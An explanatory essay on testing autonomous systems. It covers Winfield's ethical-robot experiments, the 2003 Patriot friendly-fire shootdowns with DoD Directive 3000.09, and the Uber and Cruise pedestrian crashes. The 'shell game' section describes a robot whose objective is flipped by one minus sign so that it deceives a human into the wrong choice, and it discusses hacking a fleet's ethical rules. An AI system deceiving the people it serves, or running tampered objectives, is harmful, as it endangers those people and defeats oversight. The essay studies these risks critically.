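The cause is the half-second cycle. Each time the engine runs, it compares the actions from scratch, with no record of what A was doing a moment earlier. If H and H2 are in almost equal danger, a tiny movement can reverse the result. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, a presentation by Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), describes the robot as "in effect, memoryless". In one failed run, which the team published as snapshots, A had detected danger to both stand-ins by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance. The engine had time for nine or ten fresh decisions in between.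 In the published run from the second trial, A needed only about 1.6 seconds to intercept H.

Many of the successes came from luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first, and A reached it before the tie arose. A more precise experiment would probably have produced more failures.

The team could have programmed a tie-break, but thought that ethicists rather than engineers should choose it. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov, whose fictional laws of robotics had inspired the project, had already solved this problem in a novel, where his later robots pick at random between equal evils and then stick to the choice. The 2015 presentation called sticking to the first decision "just as bad" as dithering. One reason might be that H could stop by itself, in which case a robot committed to rescuing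 H would carry on towards it while H2 fell in.

One compromise is to impose an action only when it is clearly better than the alternatives. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the work to NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. Their software imposed an action only if its score beat the next best by at least 0.2, on a scale where a person's safety runs from 0 to 1. But when Winfield's group gave a NAO the two-person dilemma, the robot dithered again. Winfield (2018), who calls it "pathologically indecisive" in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports that it ran the same code as in the one-person rescues, and that in three of five trials it set off towards one stand-in and then switched to the other.

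This fault appears only when two rescues compete, so more runs of the second trial would not have exposed it. No single component failed when H2 arrived. The cameras still tracked the robots correctly, and each half-second choice was reasonable on its own. Together the choices made a bad sequence, but the software did not score sequences. A tester who sorted scenes by the kind of moral situation might well have put both trials under "person heading for a hazard" and run only one of them.

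The team balanced the scene on purpose, so the 14 failures in 33 runs are not an estimate of how often such a robot would fail whenever two people are in danger. If one person were plainly closer to the hole, A would usually have a clear first target. Still, a second person is about the most obvious thing to add to the scene, and the team added one to make their paper more interesting.

### What the computer proved

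Winfield also worked with two computer scientists at the University of Liverpool who specialise in proving properties of programs. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which one program checks every possible run of another to see whether a stated property always holds. This form of verification can establish more than testing, which only samples the runs.

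Model checking works only if the number of possible states is finite, so they replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares. The hole was in the middle, and the robot and two simulated people started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole. They also rewrote the engine, which closed the gap in the printed rule. The new version keeps the actions that are least bad for the people and, from those, the ones least bad for the robot.

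The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that the people never fell into the hole. Sometimes they did, because the hole lay between the robot and a person, and the robot could not get to her in a straight line without falling in first. For each person, the checker did prove the weaker claim that she did not fall in if the robot registered that she was in danger and that it had a safe path to her.

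Dennis and colleagues explain that this result was an accident of the set-up rather than a solution to the two-person dilemma. They had not necessarily expected the theorem to hold for both people, since both could move towards the hole at once and the robot would have to abandon one. But the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner. From there, whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked the way to the second person, so the condition about a safe path was never met for her. The theorem therefore held for both people, even though a probability calculation on the same model showed that the first never fell in and the second fell in about 72 percent of the time.

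This model also could not have shown the dithering seen in the physical trials. The robot crossed the whole grid in one step, a simplification that made an exhaustive check possible but meant the robot could never turn back halfway through a rescue.

In a second check, Dennis and colleagues took the engine out of the grid and gave it four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 2^16, or 65,536, combinations. With all of them covered, the checker established two main results:

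- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave the robot in the hole, then every other action would put a human in the hole, put the robot in the hole, or involve a human in a collision.

So the engine follows the priorities its designers intended, whatever predictions it receives. But both results are about predicted outcomes, and the checker supplied the predictions itself and could not test whether they were true. If the cameras misplace the person, or the simulator assumes that she will walk straight on and she turns, the engine can satisfy both theorems while she falls in.

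The proof also assumes that the list of outcomes is complete. If the robot could keep someone away from the hole only by nudging her into the path of a cyclist, the engine would record the nudge as just a collision, because none of the four outcomes covers cyclists. It would then select the nudge for the same reason it selected "ahead right" in the table. The example of the truce in the open field involved a similar omission, but of a prohibition rather than a harm.

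The order of priorities also came from outside. Under the second theorem, the robot would fall into the hole rather than bump gently into somebody. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for such cases, or treat an outcome as worse in one context than in another. The engine also evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect when a harmless-looking move will leave the robot with only bad options.

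Even the dithering robot would satisfy the first theorem. When A can save only one of two stand-ins, every action leaves at least one of them in the hole. The engine may then select any action, and switch between actions twice a second, without breaking the rule.

### A better proof and a simple model of people

The Liverpool proof was still limited because it covered a rewritten engine, not the one that had driven the e-puck. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues narrowed that gap with a NAO robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote its ethical rules in a restricted style of Python that a program could translate for the model checker, so the model they verified was built from the robot's own decision code. They also added a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that logs the options and the reasons for each choice.

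They write that in an unpredictable world "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", but they can show that it acts for the right reasons, given the information it has.

Much of that information depends on the robot's assumptions about people. In these experiments there were four: the human walks in a straight line, her goal is one of the objects in the arena, she does not know which objects are dangerous, and she stops if the robot comes within half a metre. These assumptions were safe because the "human" was another NAO whose program the team controlled. A real person might step around the robot and keep going. She might also be walking towards the danger on purpose to rescue somebody else, and the robot would then be in her way.

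If every available action leaves the human in danger, a planner proposes three more, each of which moves the robot to a point on her predicted path where it could intercept her. Bremner and colleagues admit that this shortcut doesn't generalise well. The planner is no use when the right response is to shout, fetch help or move the hazard.

Winfield's group saw predictions fail even between robots. They had two robots with identical prediction engines approach each other like pedestrians on a pavement. The robots passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the remaining run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned into each other's path and did a brief "dance" before getting past. The straight-line assumption had worked well for robots that were not making predictions of their own. It failed here because both robots were doing the same calculation, as people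 also do.

In one variation of the NAO experiments, the robot called out "danger!" If the stand-in answered "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let the stand-in carry on. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about whether a person knows of the danger, because the robot finds out by asking. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) gives the example of a home-support robot that might check that a smoker knows the risks and then leave the smoker alone.

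They point out that a simulator can predict collisions well, but not threats to a person's freedom to choose. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper raised a related issue after reading the original paper. Winfield reports in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015) that she considered the robot ethical in a limited sense, but thought its design assumed consequentialist ethics, in which only outcomes count. A person may have a claim not to be knocked aside by a machine without warning, even for her own good, and a score of 4 for a collision doesn't account for that.

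### The shell game

The engine's predictions can also serve other purposes. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a version of the shell game, a street swindle in which a player guesses which cup hides the ball. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One NAO played the human and another played the helper. Only the helper had information about which button was correct. About once a second, it predicted where the player was heading and compared five options: doing nothing, going to the left or right button itself, or pointing to the left or right button. It assumed that the player would go wherever it pointed, and the player was programmed to do so.

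The software valued each predicted result by how far the player would end up from the wrong button. The value was about 0.08 for standing on the wrong button and close to 1 for standing well away from it. One line of code then determined what the helper tried to maximise:

- With the player's value, the helper was ethical. It pointed out the correct button if the player was going wrong, and otherwise did nothing.
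- With its own value instead, it was competitive and went to the correct button itself, whatever the player did.
- With the player's value multiplied by minus one, it was aggressive and tried to make the player lose.

Suppose the player is heading for the correct button. The player's value will be about 1 if the helper does nothing and about 0.08 if it points to the wrong button, so the ethical helper does nothing. Putting a minus sign in front changes these values to −1 and −0.08. The second is now higher, so the helper points to the wrong button. The sensors, the simulator and the five options are unchanged.

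Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this is unavoidable, because a robot must know what hurts people to protect them, and the same knowledge is useful for hurting them. The experiment was small, with three runs plotted for each condition, and the player was built to be gullible. It still demonstrates the reversal, and hardly needed more runs to do so, but it could not show how often people would follow a lying robot.

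The result also complicates testing. The ethical helper and the aggressive one both either stand still or wave the player over to the other button. A tester who did not know which button was correct could not tell them apart by watching. Somebody in the laboratory always knew, but in an unmodelled situation the tester may know no more than the player.

### Winfield's change of mind

The shell game made Winfield doubt the whole project. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he expressed "very serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as cars, though two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. He listed three risks. A dishonest manufacturer could build in behavior that exploits customers. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose.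 Worst of all, a hacker could change the rules of an entire fleet of driverless cars.

He thinks explicitly ethical robots are especially easy to attack because a few rules govern so much of what they do. That is a problem for the Liverpool approach. Dennis and colleagues wanted the ethics in a small, separate component so that a model checker could cover it completely, but this also makes it a convenient target. A proof about the original code no longer applies if someone changes that code, even by inserting a minus sign.

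Leaving out the ethical component would not remove the danger, however. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go in order to avoid them, so it already has much of the knowledge an attacker would need. Winfield accepts that ordinary robots can be hacked too, but he believes they are far harder to turn into weapons. That may be right for a simple machine, but it is less convincing for a car that plans its path around people.

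Until 2014, Winfield thought ethical robots were impossible. In 2025 he told a workshop at Cranfield University that there were still none in the real world, and that there probably would not be any for some years. He now considers the ethics of the people who make and use robots a much more pressing concern than ethics for the robots themselves.

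## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the US rule on testing autonomous weapons

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and the battery launches interceptor missiles at any classified as threats. Unlike the prototypes from Arkin's and Winfield's laboratories, Patriot was in regular service with trained crews.

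The Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but their rules also let them defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### One minute to decide

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains why the symbol appeared.

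The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. One of these was failure to answer an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a coded radio signal that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

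A reply on Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because a power supply had failed. Ground staff had checked the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But certain power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know that their IFF wasn't replying. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded.

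The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace and could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, which here means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it ran without people. The crew followed their rules of engagement when they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

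People therefore took part in the decision, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the software they were supposed to be checking.

### Safeguards that fail together

Mode 4, Mode 1 and a good picture of the airspace seem to be three separate protections for a friendly pilot. If each failed on one flight in 100, independently of the others, all three would fail together on one flight in a million.

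The three protections probably did not fail independently. The British inquiry believed that the missing communications equipment, which left the Patriot crew without the wider picture, might also have made it harder for them to get the Mode 1 codes. If one fault removes both of those protections, the chance of losing all three is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. These figures are invented, but a shared fault raises the combined risk whatever the exact numbers. If the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft, although the inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor.

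A tester who switches off one safeguard at a time would miss this, because the system would pass every time.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

In April, a Patriot killed Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Less is public about his death. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war, but its full report is classified. The public summary implies that the software mistook White's jet for a ballistic missile.

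The summary gives more detail about the conditions in which both mistakes happened. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the Defense Science Board found it poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

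If each of the 41,000 flights passed a battery once, and the software misidentified one in every 1,000 as a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and at most nine true ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. If the same software, with the same error rate, were used during an attack by 100 missiles with 100 friendly aircraft nearby, it would on average raise a false alarm in only one such attack out of ten, and trusting it would be sensible. The chance that an alarm is false therefore depends on the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles as well as on the error rate.

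Patriot did far better than this imaginary system, with two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 flights. But a short series of test flights would be unlikely to reveal a problem that occurs about once in 20,000 flights.

### What people already knew

The public versions of the two inquiries do not describe Patriot's pre-war tests, so one can only infer their gaps from the system's design and the crews' training. The tests probably did not include a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, a battery cut off from its headquarters, or a friendly aircraft whose crew did not know its IFF set had failed.

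Most of this was foreseeable, and some was already known. Many training exercises had exposed the poor performance of Mode 4. The Defense Science Board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that the problem had never won enough support for a lasting fix. The army knew that the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. The coalition itself had planned the 41,000 flights and written the routes for returning aircraft. The Tornado followed the published speed and height, but the people who wrote those procedures had not accounted for the Patriots' locations and range.

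The silent power failure is the part of the accident most likely to have been unforeseen. But planners had considered broken IFF equipment and written procedures for it, which a crew could use only if it knew about the fault. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended two measures that required no new ideas: a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a radio check of each aircraft after take-off.

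Any army goes to war with a long list of known defects, and the ones that matter are easier to pick out in hindsight. That is perhaps a fair excuse for the flight routes, but a weak one for Mode 4, because the classification software treated an aircraft's failure to reply as evidence that it was hostile. More imaginative testing would not have helped much, because the fault had already appeared repeatedly in exercises and nobody had repaired it.

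### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current public text, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it.

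Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires verification and validation of hardware and software, then realistic testing, first during development and later under operational conditions. Together with training and doctrine, this work has to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will do three things:

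- work as expected in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries, meaning enemies who change their methods in response to it
- finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator
- be robust enough to keep failures, and the damage they do, to a minimum

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. Software changes require new tests, and the armed services must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that programmers can quickly adapt the algorithms to new data.

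The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as one cause of failure and requires testers to analyze unanticipated behavior, but they can analyze only behavior that shows up in a test. The directive also states that minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. Arkin's governor gave more weight to holding fire than the directive does.

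Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from the review if they protect bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. A Patriot battery defending itself seems to fit this description, so the kind of weapon that killed three friendly airmen in 2003 could skip the review, though it would still have to go through the testing.

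Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that the 2023 revision weakened the requirement for these measures. The earlier text required them to "ensure" the results, and the new one requires "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, since no set of tests could ensure good behavior in every battle. But the directive gives no number for how much confidence is sufficient, so someone has to decide. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the whole revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

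### Why an enemy is worse than bad luck

The coalition's own equipment, routes and rules combined by chance to make the Tornado look like a missile, without any action by Iraq. An enemy who studies a weapon can create such circumstances on purpose.

Let p be the probability that a particular situation arises, and f the probability that the weapon makes a serious mistake in it. When situations arise by chance, the overall failure rate is the sum of p × f over all of them, so a rare situation adds little even if the weapon always fails in it. An enemy who chooses the situation can raise the failure rate to the highest f among the situations it can create, however unlikely that situation would be by chance.

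For example, suppose a weapon always fails in one odd situation and only there. If that situation arises by chance in one engagement out of 10,000, the weapon works 99.99 percent of the time. But an enemy who discovers the situation and can reproduce it could defeat every copy of the weapon in every engagement until someone changes the software. Testers with limited time sensibly begin with common situations, so they may miss failures in rare ones that an enemy could find.

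Real enemies are less powerful than this because they have to find the weakness, often without access to the weapon, and then be able to exploit it. Iraq, for example, could not have made a British power supply fail. The directive accordingly limits the testers' task to "realistic and practicable countermeasures", but someone has to judge what is practicable for an opponent with a strong motive and perhaps years to prepare. A team that plays the enemy in tests is valuable because it looks for failures instead of waiting for them to appear, though it may share the blind spots of its own military.

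The British inquiry wanted tighter criteria matched to Iraq's known missiles. These would have protected friendly pilots, but an enemy who learned them could try to stay outside them. Broader criteria catch more unfamiliar missiles but endanger more friendly aircraft, and no test can remove this trade-off. The right balance depends on who is in the sky and what the enemy has learned, so a good test result may be out of date a year later.

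An enemy may want the weapon to fire. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might try to cause friendly-fire or civilian deaths, because an allied country could respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. He was writing about future weapons and cited no case of this happening. The motive is plausible, though, so testers must consider that an enemy may try to provoke a shot as well as avoid one.

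### Limits on time, place and target

Soldiers also make deadly mistakes in situations they did not foresee. In a third Patriot incident in 2003, a battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy missile site. If people also fail when surprised, it may be enough to confine an autonomous weapon to a short period, a small area and one type of target, so that it encounters few unforeseen situations. Arkin's narrow missions and the directive's limits on time and area both rest on this reasoning.

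Patriot already had limits of this kind. The batteries defended particular areas, the campaign lasted 30 days, and the batteries were supposed to shoot only at missiles. The limit on targets failed because it depended on the software's classification. Once the software had labelled the Tornado a missile, the limit did not protect it, just as the governor's rules would not protect farmers whom the drone had labelled soldiers.

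Limits on time and place are more dependable because they can be enforced with a clock and a map, however strange the scene is. Such a limit might have saved the Tornado by keeping returning aircraft out of the Patriots' range. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this purpose. But a limit on place prevents surprises only if the people who set it know who else will be there, and in Kuwait the flight planners and air defence planners had not coordinated well enough.

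Soldiers were already part of the system in 2003 and did not catch the mistake, but human judgement could still have helped. The British inquiry thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set. The software had no category for such an aircraft, but a person could have worked out what it was, given information from somewhere other than the screen and training that encouraged them to doubt what the screen showed.

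The Patriot operators also needed more time, which is harder to provide. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the symbol had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control but accepted that heavy missile attacks required the automatic design. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements successful, the ninth probably successful, and no damage or deaths from the missiles. Speed and trust in the system helped to stop those missiles, but also led to the deaths of White and the Tornado's crew.

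### The rule in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The department had apparently published no new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. An annual review makes sense because enemies adapt to these weapons, provided the reviewers have new test results to look at.

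The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for fast adoption of military AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". It also calls for rigorous testing and for standard test methods within 120 days. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was meant for, which is close to behaving well in unmodelled situations, but it doesn't explain how to test for that. A week later, Gallego argued in his letter that a 90-day rewrite left little time to analyse what weaker safeguards might do.

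The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, although its work under the directive on autonomous weapons grows with every new weapon of this kind and every significant software change.

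In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that the Pentagon's policies did not describe specific processes for applying leading practices to weapons testing (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). The finding concerned weapons in general. A second GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence*, came out in October 2026 and covered how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. By then the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI.

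GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The six answers are hard to interpret, since testing is partly meant to find risks. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because somebody has to be watching when real conditions differ from those tested. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the office promoting responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. None of these findings measures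 how often an AI-enabled weapon attacks the wrong target.

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The Patriot crews of 2003 were also involved, so that assurance leaves open how much time and independent information the human will have.

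Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its planners wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the military buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Only combat tests a system against a real enemy, and it can expose failures that nobody thought to simulate. But the people hurt in such a test have not volunteered for it. The results also depend on what the military counts, since Patriot's record in 2003 would have been almost perfect if the military had counted only Iraqi missiles.

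According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate committee's defence bill would put a similar command in charge of its own operational testing. That could make tests quicker and better suited to what units need, but it could also leave the decision to report a fault to people under pressure to deploy the weapon.

Like Patriot, defences against drones must quickly pick out small threats among friendly aircraft. In September 2026 Hegseth told the services to reuse one another's test results and to grant interim approval where testing indicates low or manageable risk. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. These rules are a reasonable way to avoid delays that could themselves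 lead to deaths, but much depends on what reviewers count as a material change. A Patriot battery that moved to Kuwait in 2003 could have kept the same radar, missiles and software, but it would have had thousands of friendly flights overhead for every enemy missile.

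## Two pedestrians the software misread: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Five years later in San Francisco, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, ran over a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

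As with the Patriot batteries, the outcome depended heavily on how software classified something its sensors had already detected. But the decision was easier for the cars than for the missile crews, because braking for a harmless object rarely kills anyone.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the Volvo's recorded data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Its radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. At 44 mph, hard braking could have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds.

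| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
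| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Emergency; holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds, but only because it was approaching a right turn. The employee took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after.

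### How each new label erased her path

The software classified every object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and most labels came with a likely goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the likely goal was to continue along the lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

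At an ordinary walking pace of about four feet per second, Herzberg would have moved 16 feet sideways in four seconds, clearly crossing the road. But in the 0.3 seconds after the software relabelled her a vehicle, she would have moved only about a foot. With so little history, the prediction depended mainly on her assumed goal, and the software projected her along the next lane while she was walking across it.

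The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and that label might not have been enough. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It might still have used her speed and direction to predict that she would cross if it had kept the same label throughout, but it discarded the record of her earlier movement when it changed the label.

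### The delay before braking

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of the deceleration the car could achieve on that road. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The driver got no warning when the delay began.

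If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking immediately, within its limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The four seconds before that mattered more, because the car had detected her and did not respond.

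### The driver and the company

Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes and relied on the driver to catch them. Her phone was streaming a television show during the whole trip, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

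This ranking seems a little generous to Uber. Research cited in the investigation shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures when failures are rare. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. A person watching for rare failures is an unreliable backup, and improving the software without fixing every fault may make that person even less reliable.

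Uber had also removed other protections. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It filmed the drivers but rarely reviewed the videos, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

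Herzberg was crossing illegally, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement. The NTSB counted her crossing as another contributing factor. But she had a right not to be run over even outside a crosswalk, and Arizona law requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any road.

### Thrown into the lane in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, at 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She walked through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at almost 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

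Cruise (2024) published the most detailed account of what happened next in a regulatory filing that included two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, cautions that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants and that much of its analysis is redacted.

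The taxi's software had tracked the woman and the Nissan accurately, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and she landed in front of the taxi 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The taxi sent its first braking command about half a second after she landed and hit her at 18.6 mph, having slowed by only half a mile per hour.

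Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either. To stop in time, the taxi would have had to request braking at the moment she landed. That calculation is based on the taxi's actual speed, but a slower taxi would have had more time to stop. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, questions the speed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). He points out that the taxi sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time. California law appears to require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk even when the light is green.

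### Pulling over with a woman underneath

After the impact, the taxi braked to a stop. Its collision software was then designed to either keep it there or pull it over out of traffic, depending partly on where on the car the impact had occurred. After a frontal collision with a person, the taxi was supposed to make an emergency stop. After a side collision, it could move to the edge of the outermost lane, on the assumption that nobody was in front of it or under it.

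To locate the impact, the software used its last tracking data for the woman. Just before the collision, the sensors that supplied this data could detect only her raised leg, so the software wrongly placed her at the side of the taxi and recorded a side collision. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and might have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

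When choosing a fallback, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a person, so, unlike Uber's in Tempe, it did not need to recognise a pedestrian to respond correctly. Its error was to put the woman it had hit in the wrong place, whereas Uber's software had a position for Herzberg but misclassified her. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

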